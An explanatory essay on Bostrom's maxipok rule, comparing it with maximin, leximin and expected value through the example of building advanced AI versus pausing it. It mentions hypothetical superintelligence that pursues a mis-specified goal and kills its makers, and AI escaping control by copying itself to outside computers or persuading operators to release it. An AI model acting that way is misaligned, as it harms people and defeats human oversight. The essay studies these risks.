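# Maxipok: choosing the option least likely to end in existential catastrophe when every worst case is catastrophic

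## The decision problem: options whose worst cases are all catastrophic

Maxipok is a rule for decisions that could affect whether humanity has a long and good future. It favors the option most likely to avoid an existential catastrophe, roughly, an event that ends humanity's history early or permanently ruins its prospects. Nick Bostrom (2013) offered it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humankind as a whole. The name is short for "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'".

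The rule is also relevant to a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A cautious person may pick the option whose worst case is least bad, but this method gives no answer when every option could end in an equally bad catastrophe. The choice between building advanced artificial intelligence now and pausing its development may be an example.

### Options, states and outcomes

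Decision theorists break a choice into options, states and outcomes. Options, which the literature often calls "acts", are the things the chooser can do. States are ways the world might be that affect the result but that the chooser cannot control. An outcome is what results from taking a given option in a given state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, where the two states are rain and no rain. A walker who takes the umbrella stays dry in either state but has to carry it. A walker who leaves it behind gets wet if it rains, and otherwise stays dry with nothing to carry.

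Exactly one state is true, and every option must be available in every state. The chooser can therefore make a table with a row for each option and a column for each state, and put a number in each cell for how good that outcome is. In the umbrella example, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. The probability of rain is 0.6.

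Under maximin, the chooser picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Leximin adds a step for ties. If the worst outcomes are equally bad, the chooser compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on until one option is better. An option's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who goes by expected value picks the option with the highest average.

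A maximin chooser takes the umbrella, because the worst case with it is worth 5 and the worst case without it is worth 0. A chooser who maximizes expected value also takes it, because taking it is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4. If the probability of rain falls to 0.1, the expected value of leaving the umbrella at home rises to 9, so the expected-value chooser leaves it. The maximin chooser still takes it, because probabilities play no part in maximin.

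That makes maximin a natural candidate when the chooser has no probabilities. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Maskin (1979) analysed both maximin and leximin (there called "lexicographic maximin") as rules for complete ignorance, where the chooser cannot assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. Maximin also appeals to people who have probabilities but care above all about avoiding the worst outcome. *Minimizing Maximin*, a paper on choice under ignorance, points out that no strategy is more cautious.

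Leximin differs from maximin only when options tie under maximin. Suppose one option could yield 0, 3 or 8 and another could yield 0, 5 or 6. Both have a worst case of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Leximin ranks the second option higher because its second-worst outcome is 5, compared with 3 for the first.

### Existential catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and severely limit its potential. An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself, either the premature extinction of that life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future.

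The word "permanent" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore doesn't count a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as existential, though both would be extremely horrible. In the 2013 paper he ties "premature" to technological maturity, a condition in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. If humanity reaches that condition, realizes a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies out because the universe can no longer support life, no existential catastrophe has taken place. "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes more than *Homo sapiens*, so our descendants could continue it even if they had changed so much that biologists would put them in another species.

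The same paper divides existential catastrophes into four classes, in which "humanity" has this wide sense:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilization might collapse and never recover, or collapse and recover over and over, or level off at a plateau far below what was possible.
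- Flawed realization: humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that allows only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can put the flaw right afterwards.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

Only the first class requires that humanity die out. Bostrom considers the other three comparably serious, because most of what an existential catastrophe destroys lies in the future, and that future can be lost while people go on living. A pause in AI development could therefore lead to an existential catastrophe, even though the pause itself kills nobody.

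### How building and pausing can each go wrong

The danger of building superintelligence is the more familiar one. Bostrom listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the routes to extinction as early as 2002. The makers of a system far more intelligent than any human might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, and its intelligence might leave nobody able to stop it. In his example, people ask the system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The system does this without ill will, because its makers have lost control of it and the goal they gave it leaves out everything else they care about.

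Building could also end in flawed realization. One of Bostrom's examples in the 2013 paper is a world in which machine intelligence has replaced biological intelligence but the machines lack consciousness. Such a civilization might be immensely rich and capable, but no one would be there to enjoy it.

Whether pausing is a safe alternative depends on what would happen during the pause and after it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that there is no risk-free baseline, only a choice between risky trajectories. During a pause, about 170,000 people a day would continue to die of disease, ageing and other causes. Humanity would also stay exposed to existential risks from other sources, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. These harms do not amount to a catastrophe on the definition above unless one of the other risks comes true, but a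 pause also has its own worst case, which is that it never ends.

Bostrom describes a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban" and suggests two ways this might happen. The first is procrastination. People give much more weight to a near danger than to a distant one, so each time the technology's launch date arrives they may decide "not today" and set another. The second can happen even if people's preferences are consistent over time. If the people with influence over the decision are always healthy and not very old, they will always have decades to live and good personal reasons to wait, and by the time those decades have passed, a new cohort with its own reasons will have replaced them. More directly, governments could write an indefinite pause into law, as the forum post *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* observes.

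The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who pauses. A leading company that slows down alone can do so only until a competitor catches up. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global prohibition is more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. In his 2013 paper, he had already described an extreme version, a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He suggested that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

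*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay addressed to people who give great moral weight to the far future, argues that a permanent pause on AI belongs in the same category as extinction. According to the essay, humanity's long-term potential lies in such things as settling other star systems, mastering biology and protecting itself from natural disasters, all of which are practically infeasible without advanced AI. A humanity that never builds it might therefore live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well off as people are in the 21st century, until an asteroid or a supervolcano wiped it out. By the essay's illustrative figure, it would have realized about a billionth of the value that was possible.

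The weak step is the claim that humanity needs advanced AI to reach technological maturity. The essay supports it partly by arguing that AI could greatly accelerate scientific projects that might otherwise take millennia, but this shows only that progress might be slower without AI. Even enormous delays matter little on the relevant timescales. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief", and *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites his earlier conclusion that a delay of more than 10 million years may be justified if it lowers existential risk by a single percentage point. A long pause is therefore a catastrophe only if it closes off most of what humanity could have achieved. For that reason, a pause that never ends may count as permanent stagnation, though whether it must is debatable.

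There are also reasons to think such a pause is unlikely. Bostrom thinks competition among several actors would probably prevent indefinite delay, and the worry grows mainly where a single dominant actor or a coordinated international body controls the timing. He also noted in 2013 that a plateau is more likely to be broken the longer the period one considers, though what follows could be collapse and extinction as well as technological maturity. None of this helps someone who follows maximin, because that rule compares options by their worst outcomes, however improbable those are.

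### An example with invented numbers

A small table shows the difficulty. Its probabilities and values are invented for illustration and are not estimates of the real risks.

| | State 1: AI built now escapes control (probability 0.20) | State 2: a pause becomes permanent (probability 0.05) | State 3: neither (probability 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Pause | 30 | 0 | 90 |

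Each state is a fact about how the world would respond, and it holds whichever option the chooser takes. In state 1, advanced AI would escape human control if anyone built it now, and in state 2, a pause would become permanent if anyone began one. The chooser does not know which state is actual. Higher numbers represent better outcomes, and only 0 represents existential catastrophe. Pausing in state 1 leads to a future worth 30, which is acceptable but well short of the best available, and building in state 2 leads to a future worth 40.

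Building has its worst outcome in state 1 and pausing has its worst outcome in state 2. Both are 0, so the options tie under maximin. Better information about the probabilities would not break the tie, because both worst outcomes would still be 0 if the probability of state 1 fell from 0.20 to one in ten thousand or rose to 0.90.

The table has no column for a world in which AI built now would escape control and a pause would also become permanent. Both options would yield 0 there, and maximin would still tie. The table also gives both options 90 in state 3, as if a pause that ends in good time did no harm. That is a fair approximation for someone concerned with the whole future of humankind, for whom a delay of a few years or decades matters little, but a poor one for someone concerned with people alive today, many of whom would die during the pause. Bostrom adopts the second standpoint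 in the 2026 paper.

The two zeros in the table are a simplification. Maximin ties only if the worst outcomes are exactly equal, and extinction and permanent stagnation need not be. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* puts extinction at 0 and stagnation at a billionth of the possible value. With those figures, pausing now has a slightly better worst case, so a maximin chooser must pause however likely it is that the pause will never end. Few people would want a difference of one billionth to settle such a question. Treating the two catastrophes as equal keeps the choice from depending on a difference that is tiny compared with what either catastrophe would destroy.

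When the worst cases tie, a maximin chooser needs a second rule. One candidate is leximin, which also ignores probabilities. Another is maxipok, which would choose the tied option least likely to end in existential catastrophe. Bostrom proposed maxipok as an alternative to maximin, not as a tie-breaker.

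## What maxipok says and why Bostrom proposed it

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom stated the rule as "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any future without an existential disaster. He restated it in his 2013 paper, changing "okay" to "OK" and "disaster" to "catastrophe". To apply the rule, the chooser adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes without existential catastrophe under each option, then takes the option with the highest total.

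Both times he limited the claim. Maxipok is "at best" a rule of thumb and not "a principle of absolute validity", because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. He meant it to help people set priorities, since he thought altruism was scarce and too much of it went to projects that make people feel good while achieving little. In 2002 he added that existential risk is especially likely to lose out to such projects, because working to prevent a catastrophe brings little emotional reward when the goal is abstract and nobody is being hurt yet.

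The 2013 version is for "impersonal moral action", meaning action out of concern for humankind as a whole. Bostrom explains "impersonal" in his 2026 paper on superintelligence. An impersonal perspective takes in everyone who might ever exist and makes existential risk a central concern, while a person-affecting perspective considers only the interests of people who already exist, which makes the risk of individual death stand out. In a version he posted online, he glosses the impersonal perspective as "xrisk-minimization". Someone choosing for a patient, a family or the present citizens of a country is not acting from impersonal concern in this sense, so the case for maxipok may not apply to them.

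In 2002 Bostrom also called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", a phrase he dropped in 2013. To satisfice, in the economist Herbert Simon's sense, is to look for something good enough instead of the best. Maxipok treats every outcome that avoids existential catastrophe as OK, so it makes no distinction between a civilization that flourishes across the galaxy and one that only just escapes counting as ruined.

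An ordinary satisficer could settle for an option with a decent chance of avoiding catastrophe, but a follower of maxipok must find the option with the best chance. Operations researchers know this combination of satisficing and maximizing. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, studied three objectives for planning when some of the data vary at random: the highest expected value, the lowest variance and the highest probability of reaching a goal. They used the third, their "P model", to compare Simon's idea of satisficing with the more traditional objectives. Maxipok has the same form, with avoiding existential catastrophe as the goal.

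### Safety before speed

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), published between the two statements of the rule, gives a fuller case for putting existential risk first. It begins with the potential lives lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling it would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, might conclude that nothing matters more than speeding up technology.

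Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters much more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the years or decades of delay we could realistically cause or prevent are a small part of the time available, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose nearly everything. He therefore estimates that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

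A simplified calculation shows where a figure of that size comes from. Suppose the future lasts a billion years once settlement begins and produces the same value each year. Raising the probability of that future by one percentage point is then worth 1% of its value, or 10 million years' worth. The acceptable delay grows in proportion to the length of the future.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. They could replace the instruction to maximize expected total utility with a simpler one, to minimize existential risk. This rule is effectively maxipok, though he doesn't use the name, and he presents it as a consequence of utilitarianism, not as an independent principle.

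The same paper shows that treating existential risk as an overriding concern depends heavily on the impersonal standpoint. Suppose a utilitarian cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway, and thinks nobody alive today will live to benefit from the settlement of space. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would cut short the lives of those alive at the time, by about 40 years each on average. Bostrom puts that loss on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease, which makes existential risk very important but not overriding. If some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit, they would lose far more in a catastrophe, but they would also lose far more from delay, because they could die waiting, so this utilitarian must balance speed against safety.

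### Deriving the rule from expected value

The step from expected value to maxipok takes only a little algebra. Divide an option's possible outcomes into OK outcomes and existential catastrophes. Let P(OK) be the probability of an OK outcome, V(OK) the average value of the option's OK outcomes, and V(catastrophe) the average value of its catastrophic ones, weighting each outcome by its probability. V(OK) is the option's survival value, its expected value on the assumption that no existential catastrophe occurs. The option's expected value is then:

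EV = P(OK) × V(OK) + (1 − P(OK)) × V(catastrophe)

Now suppose that V(OK) is the same for every option, and that V(catastrophe) is too. Rearranging gives:

EV = V(catastrophe) + P(OK) × (V(OK) − V(catastrophe))

Only P(OK) now differs between options. As long as an OK outcome is better than a catastrophe, the option with the highest P(OK) also has the highest expected value. Bostrom similarly says at the end of the 2013 paper that, given certain assumptions, making the right decision simplifies to following maxipok.

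This derivation requires that the value of an OK outcome, V(OK), and the value of a catastrophe each stay the same across options, and whether V(OK) does is disputed. The stakes don't have to be large. The ranking would be the same if an OK outcome were worth 2 and a catastrophe 1.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, separate the two ways in which an action can change the value of the future. They compare the action with a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money. If catastrophe has a value of zero, the gain in expected value is the sum of two terms:

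- Existential impact: the change in P(OK), multiplied by the baseline's survival value.
- Trajectory impact: the change in survival value, multiplied by the action's P(OK).

If survival value never changes, the second term is always zero and only the first can distinguish one action from another.

Maxipok and expected value always agree when the options have equal survival values, but they can also agree when those values differ. In the invented example of building AI or pausing, P(OK) is 0.80 for building and 0.95 for pausing, so maxipok favors pausing. Expected value also favors pausing, by 73.5 to 69.5, even though building has the higher survival value (about 87, against 77 for pausing). The extra safety outweighs the loss in quality here, but with other numbers it might not.

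Bostrom himself has given two examples in which the assumptions fail. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, he said that maxipok could give the wrong answer if there were a large risk of a "hell scenario", an outcome far worse than an ordinary existential catastrophe. It might then be right to accept slightly more existential risk to make hell less likely. In this example, V(catastrophe) differs between options. His other example was a change that shifts the course of the future without drastically curtailing it, in which case V(OK) differs.

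### What a millionth of a percentage point is worth

Large stakes matter when people compare existential risk with other causes. Bostrom's lowest estimate of the number of future lives, from 2013, leaves out space settlement and digital minds. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.

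One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so lowering existential risk by that amount saves an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. By the same calculation, lowering the risk by a full percentage point would save an expected 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people alive today.

His largest estimate in that passage is 10⁵² lives, most of them digital. Assuming this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, he values reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at 10²⁰ lives. His figures actually multiply to 10³⁰, but the error doesn't affect his argument, since both numbers are far larger than the Earth's population. He takes such figures to suggest that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk may be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain, though he notes that extremely small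 chances raise unresolved problems for such reasoning.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) calls the figure of a hundred million lives misleading, though not strictly false. The calculation works only if 10⁻⁸ is an absolute reduction, subtracted from the total risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk is *r* in every century, humanity's chance of surviving them all is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000, which is practically zero unless *r* is minute. For the chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, the risk would have to fall below about two in a million per century. Many estimates for the present century are between 15 and 20 percent, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. A reduction that looks tiny could therefore require an enormous improvement, much of it in centuries that people today can hardly influence.

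The objection is strong if risk stays at a similar level from century to century, and much weaker if it falls. If humanity has a good chance of surviving the rest of the billion years once it gets through this century, a small reduction in this century's risk raises the chance of having the whole future by nearly as much. Thorstad uses the name "Time of Perils Hypothesis" for the view that risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level, and mostly sets it aside. Bostrom believes something close to it. He expects little danger after technological maturity, partly because a disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilization with many self-sustaining space colonies. That reason does not support the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth.

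In the 2014 talk, Bostrom restated maxipok as minimizing "the integral of existential risk", meaning the total risk humanity faces over time. An action that makes this decade safer but later centuries more dangerous could therefore be the wrong choice under maxipok.

### Assumptions and other moral grounds

The comparison with saving lives today needs more assumptions than the algebra does. Bostrom supposes that people's lives usually have significant positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also supposes that a life of a given length and quality is worth the same whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 10⁻⁸ is valid only if a 10⁻⁸ chance of saving 10¹⁶ people is worth as much as saving 10⁸ people for certain. Someone who is averse to risk, or who discounts very small probabilities, could accept all of Bostrom's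 claims about the value of lives and still reject the comparison.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom allows for some discounting of the future, and for value that grows less than proportionally with the number of lives, as long as a significant part of that value still adds up across lives. Because the initial estimate is so high, even a heavily reduced one can be very large. But some objections do more than reduce the estimate. Thorstad mentions the view that there is no moral reason to create happy people just because they would be happy. If that is right, most of the 10¹⁶ lives drop out of the calculation, and a larger number would not change this. He also lists objections based on rights, on people's freedom to pursue their own projects, and on duties that may come first, such as making amends for past wrongs.

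Bostrom also gives non-utilitarian reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end that project or drastically reduce its scope. It would also frustrate many people's strong preferences, and most of the world's population might, after informed discussion, want their governments to guard against it. Bostrom also suggests that we may have a custodial duty to pass on what earlier generations left us, and that many religious traditions would condemn humanity destroying itself. For readers with no settled moral theory, he argues by analogy that if we have a moral reason to prevent a disaster that would kill a few people, and a stronger reason to prevent one that would kill many, we presumably have a still stronger reason to prevent one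 that would kill everyone.

Bostrom also defends maxipok on the grounds that we may not yet know what the best future would look like, or even be able to imagine it. If so, it would be wise to keep our options open until our descendants have better judgment and greater powers. An existential catastrophe would close most of those options.

These arguments broaden the support for reducing existential risk, but they do not establish maxipok. Loyalty to a shared project and custodial duty are both reasons to protect it, but neither implies that we should always choose the option with the highest probability of survival. Bostrom acknowledges that moral theories may differ substantially over how much priority existential risk should have. He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. One might be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

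### Three uses of the rule

Bostrom himself uses maxipok as a guide to where effort will do the most good. In the 2014 talk he compares it to how a chess program evaluates a position. The program cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position by rough signs such as the number of pieces on each side and the king's safety. Someone trying to do the most good for all time has a similar problem. "Maximize expected value" may state the goal correctly, but it gives little help with any particular choice. Existential risk is easier to reason about, and he thinks lowering it usually serves the larger goal.

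Maxipok doesn't specify which actions make an existential catastrophe less likely, so Bostrom looks for more concrete aims, such as greater wisdom, more international cooperation, and faster progress on protective technologies than on dangerous ones. It can be hard to tell whether even a trivial improvement helps. He imagines an administrator who sets up a mailing list for a computer science department, which then runs a little better. That may speed up AI and so, perhaps, make the world worse in expectation.

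The expected-value argument supports this first use best, because a rule of thumb can be useful even if it has exceptions. The assumptions need only hold well enough for people who follow maxipok to do more good than they would by following some other simple guide. It must also be possible to lower the risk with a reasonable amount of money and effort. Working on a large problem is not always effective, so Bostrom recommends concentrating on existential safety on the condition that it achieves far more expected good than the alternatives.

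Maxipok can also be used more ambitiously, as a complete decision rule that always selects the option with the highest P(OK). The derivation supports this only where survival value and the value of catastrophe are the same for every option, or differ too little to change the ranking. Suppose a government can either save a million more lives or lower existential risk by one part in 10³⁰. Under the complete rule, it should lower the risk. But with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that reduction is worth only 10⁻¹⁴ of a life, so saving the million has the higher expected value. Someone who accepts the derivation because they believe in expected value should therefore abandon maxipok whenever it conflicts with expected value.

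MacAskill and Assadi read Bostrom as suggesting that existential risk should be the sole priority for altruists who care equally about all times. His 2003 phrase "one, two, three and four" fits that reading, but he later described maxipok more mildly, as an aid to setting priorities. The version they test is narrower than a complete decision rule, covering only the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future. It says that an action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, any action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

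Using maxipok as a tie-breaker after maximin is not Bostrom's idea. He rejects maximin altogether because he thinks it implies that we should party as if there were no tomorrow.

Expected value is a poor justification for using maxipok to break ties in maximin, because it conflicts with maximin itself. Suppose option A gives an even chance of 1 or 90, while option B gives a 1% chance of 0 and a 99% chance of 90. Both 0 and 1 are existential catastrophes, though 1 is very slightly less bad. Maximin chooses A because its worst case is better by 1. There is no tie, so the chooser never applies maxipok. But A's expected value is only 45.5, while B's is 89.1. Anyone who believes in expected value should therefore object to using maximin at all, even when there is no tie.

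People who adopt maximin have usually already set expected value aside. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) describes maximin as one of several plausible alternatives to expected value in ambiguous situations. Someone who adopted maximin because they had no idea how likely the outcomes were cannot use maxipok to break a tie until they can at least judge which option is less likely to end in catastrophe. Someone who has probabilities but rejects expected value out of extreme caution can apply maxipok, but they need a reason to do so that does not depend on expected value.

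There is such a reason in the simplest case, where every existential catastrophe is equally bad and every OK outcome is equally good. The option with the higher P(OK) then has a better chance of the good result and a smaller chance of the bad one, with no offsetting disadvantage. Even a very cautious person can prefer it without calculating an average. Decision theorists call this relation stochastic dominance: for any level of value, the better option is at least as likely to reach it, and for some level it is more likely.

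The argument fails when OK outcomes differ in value. In the example of building and pausing, pausing has a 0.95 chance of an outcome worth at least 30, against 0.80 for building. But building has a 0.80 chance of an outcome worth at least 40, against 0.75 for pausing, so neither option dominates the other. A maximin chooser who breaks this tie with maxipok must therefore explain why avoiding catastrophe matters more than reaching any higher level of value.

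## How breaking ties by probability differs from leximin

In the example of building AI or pausing, leximin and maxipok break the tie in opposite ways. To use leximin, the chooser lists each option's outcomes from worst to best:

- Build now: 0, 40, 90
- Pause: 0, 30, 90

The worst outcomes are equal, so the chooser compares the second-worst. Building has 40 and pausing has 30, so leximin favors building.

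Maxipok selects pausing because its P(OK) is 0.95, compared with 0.80 for building. Maximizing expected value leads to the same choice here, but it could lead to leximin's choice if the acceptable outcomes had different values.

State 3, in which neither danger is real, is the same for both options, so the choice depends on states 1 and 2. Maxipok considers only whether it is more likely that AI built now would escape control or that a pause would become permanent. Leximin instead compares the value of building in a world where a pause would have lasted forever (40) with the value of pausing in a world where AI would have escaped (30). The chooser has to judge which of these two futures is better, regardless of how likely each one is. If the probability of state 1 rose to 0.94 and that of state 3 fell to 0.01, building would have a 94% chance of ending in catastrophe, and leximin would still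 favor it.

| Rule | What the chooser must supply | What makes no difference | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A ranking of the options' worst outcomes | Probabilities, and every outcome above the worst | None (tie) |
| Leximin | A ranking of all outcomes, across options and states | Probabilities, and the size of the gaps between outcomes | Build |
| Maxipok | A line between acceptable and catastrophic outcomes, and a judgment of which option is less likely to end in catastrophe | Differences in value between outcomes on the same side of the line | Pause |
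| Expected value | A number for the value of each outcome and for the probability of each state | How widely an option's outcomes spread around their average | Pause |

Leximin requires only an order of outcomes, not a measurement of their value. In Maskin's characterization, the choice stays the same however much the gaps between outcomes grow or shrink, as long as their order does not change. Building would win whether by 31 to 30 or by 40 to 30. Maxipok is even less sensitive to value, but its choice depends heavily on where the line between catastrophic and other outcomes falls.

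Leximin has a clear advantage when two options end in catastrophe in exactly the same states. The options tie under maxipok even if one is better in every other state, but leximin picks the better one. Someone who breaks ties with maxipok may therefore need a third rule for the ties that remain.

### Counting states and weighing them

Leximin also has a weakness when worst cases tie. In *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, Blume defines the rule as counting the states in which each option yields the lowest value and preferring the option with fewer. If the counts are equal, the chooser compares counts for the next-lowest value, and so on. In one of Blume's examples, the first option yields 30, 60, 10 and 50 in four states and the second yields 30, 10, 70 and 10. Leximin favors the first because it yields 10 only once.

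The result can therefore depend on how finely the chooser divides up the states. Suppose the chooser notices that AI could escape in two ways, by copying itself to outside computers or by persuading its operators to release it. State 1 becomes two states with the same outcomes as before, and the lists become:

- Build now: 0, 0, 40, 90
- Pause: 0, 30, 30, 90

Leximin now ranks pausing above building, because pausing's second-worst outcome is worth 30 and building's is worth 0. Only the description of the world has changed. If the chooser instead splits state 2, perhaps into a ban that never lapses and a launch that people put off forever, leximin ranks building first again. Maxipok ranks the options the same way under all of these descriptions, because the probabilities of the two new states add up to the probability of the old one.

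Maskin thinks the condition that best captures complete ignorance is that splitting a state should not affect the choice. Maximin fully satisfies this condition. Leximin satisfies only a weaker version, which applies when no outcome of one option is exactly as good as any outcome of another. The weaker version doesn't cover options whose worst cases tie, so leximin's choice between them can depend on an arbitrary division of states. These are the cases where a maximin chooser would want leximin as a tie-breaker.

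One remedy is to ignore states and list only the different outcomes each option could have. Alcalde-Unzu, Arlegi and Ballester (2012), in *Uncertainty with ordinal likelihood information*, note that people can partition the states of nature arbitrarily, and that lists of outcomes avoid this problem. Building then always has the list 0, 40, 90 and pausing the list 0, 30, 90, so leximin favors building no matter how many routes to escape there are. But someone who suspects that building can go wrong in many ways and pausing in few might reasonably want that to count.

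The other remedy is to make all the states equally likely. In the example, the chooser could divide the world into 20 states, each with a probability of 0.05. AI built now would escape in four of them, a pause would become permanent in one, and neither would happen in the other 15. Building then yields 0 in four states and pausing yields 0 in only one, so leximin favors pausing. In general, if the states are equally likely and all catastrophes share the lowest value, the option with the fewest catastrophic states also has the highest P(OK). Leximin then agrees with maxipok whenever the options differ in P(OK), and when they do not, it goes on to compare the acceptable outcomes.

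So the two rules disagree in the original example because leximin counts a state with probability 0.20 and a state with probability 0.05 as one state each. Someone with no idea of the probabilities cannot correct for this, because dividing the world into equally likely states requires knowing how likely the states are.

Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues also describe a pessimistic rule that stands between leximin and maxipok. The chooser can rank each option's outcomes from most to least likely, without assigning probabilities, but cannot compare likelihoods across options. The chooser first compares the worst outcomes and, if they are equally bad, prefers the option whose worst outcome ranks lower in likelihood among that option's own outcomes. The chooser compares the next-worst outcomes only if those ranks also match, whereas under ordinary leximin the chooser would compare them as soon as the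 worst outcomes tied.

In the AI example, catastrophe is the second most likely of the three outcomes of building and the least likely of the three outcomes of pausing, so this rule favors pausing. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues derive the rule from four general conditions on choice, at least for options with the same number of possible outcomes. So it isn't arbitrary for a pessimist to consider how likely the worst outcome is before considering the second-worst outcome.

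But ranking outcomes by probability within each option is a poor guide to which option is safer. Suppose option A has three outcomes with probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the last is a catastrophe. Option B's outcomes have probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the second is an equally bad catastrophe. The rule picks A because catastrophe is A's least likely outcome but B's second most likely, even though catastrophe is three times as likely under A. Maxipok picks B, but this requires comparing the chance of catastrophe across options. Whether someone who follows maximin may make that comparison is a separate question.

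### Partying as if there were no tomorrow

Bostrom's own argument against maximin starts from the fact that nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, and it doesn't involve ties. He made it in 2002 and repeated it almost word for word in 2013. His example is a vacuum phase transition, a hypothetical breakdown of the present state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. One could have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and be about to reach us.

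Bostrom takes imminent extinction to be the worst case for every option, since it might happen whatever we do. Maximin compares options by their worst cases, so under maximin the best action is the one that would bring the greatest benefit if extinction were imminent. This implies that we should all start partying "as if there were no tomorrow". Bostrom finds this tempting but implausible, since there might be a tomorrow, "especially if we play our cards right".

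A second table illustrates the argument with invented numbers. In it, 1 and 2 both represent existential catastrophes, one of which comes after a more enjoyable final year.

| | A vacuum bubble arrives next year (probability one in a trillion) | No bubble arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Party | 2 | 10 |
| Work on safety | 1 | 90 |

Maximin favors partying because the worst case is 2 for partying and 1 for working. The 80 points lost by partying if no bubble arrives don't affect the choice.

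The economist Kenneth Arrow objected to maximin on similar grounds in 1951. *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, by Sniedovich, reproduces Arrow's example. One action yields 100 under one hypothesis and 0 under another, and a second action yields 1 under both. Maximin favors the second. Arrow thought it unreasonable for such a small gain under one hypothesis to outweigh the chance of a large gain under the other, especially since no amount of evidence about the hypotheses would change the choice.

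Every option seems to carry some chance of extinction, but it is less clear that partying has the best worst case. If everyone stopped working, humanity might starve, which is arguably worse than a sudden end. Maximin would then favor working, unless working could also lead to something just as bad, and we can probably imagine a way it could. It is therefore doubtful that maximin recommends partying, but the underlying objection still holds because the choice depends on the most horrible possible disaster, however improbable.

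One formal defense of maximin does not extend to this case. The mathematician John Milnor showed in 1954 that a short list of axioms for choice without probabilities leads to maximin. In *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, Puppe and Schlag (2006) prove that these axioms still lead to maximin when different states have different possible outcomes, provided that the payoffs achievable in different states overlap. In the table above they do not overlap, because the best outcome with a bubble is worth 2 and the worst without one is worth 10. Accepting maximin because of this proof therefore does not commit someone to partying.

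The party argument also requires the chooser to rank catastrophes. Maximin favors partying only because 2 is more than 1. If the chooser treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad, both numbers become 0 and the options tie. Maxipok would then favor working on safety, as long as that made some other catastrophe less likely.

People who rank catastrophes finely therefore have to answer Bostrom's party argument, but they will rarely face tied worst cases, because two possible last years are almost never equally good. People who treat all catastrophes as equally bad can ignore the party argument but need a tie-breaker.

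Treating them as equal has a precedent in maximin problems described by Sniedovich, where an option has to meet a fixed requirement as well as produce a good payoff. Any outcome that violates the requirement gets a value of minus infinity, whatever its payoff, so meeting the requirement always comes first. If the requirement is to avoid existential catastrophe, an enjoyable final year before a catastrophe adds nothing to an outcome's value. But the chooser must then give the same value to extinction, permanent stagnation and anything worse than either. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom allows that risks of "hellish severity", worse than death or nonexistence, are conceivable, but he does not explore them.

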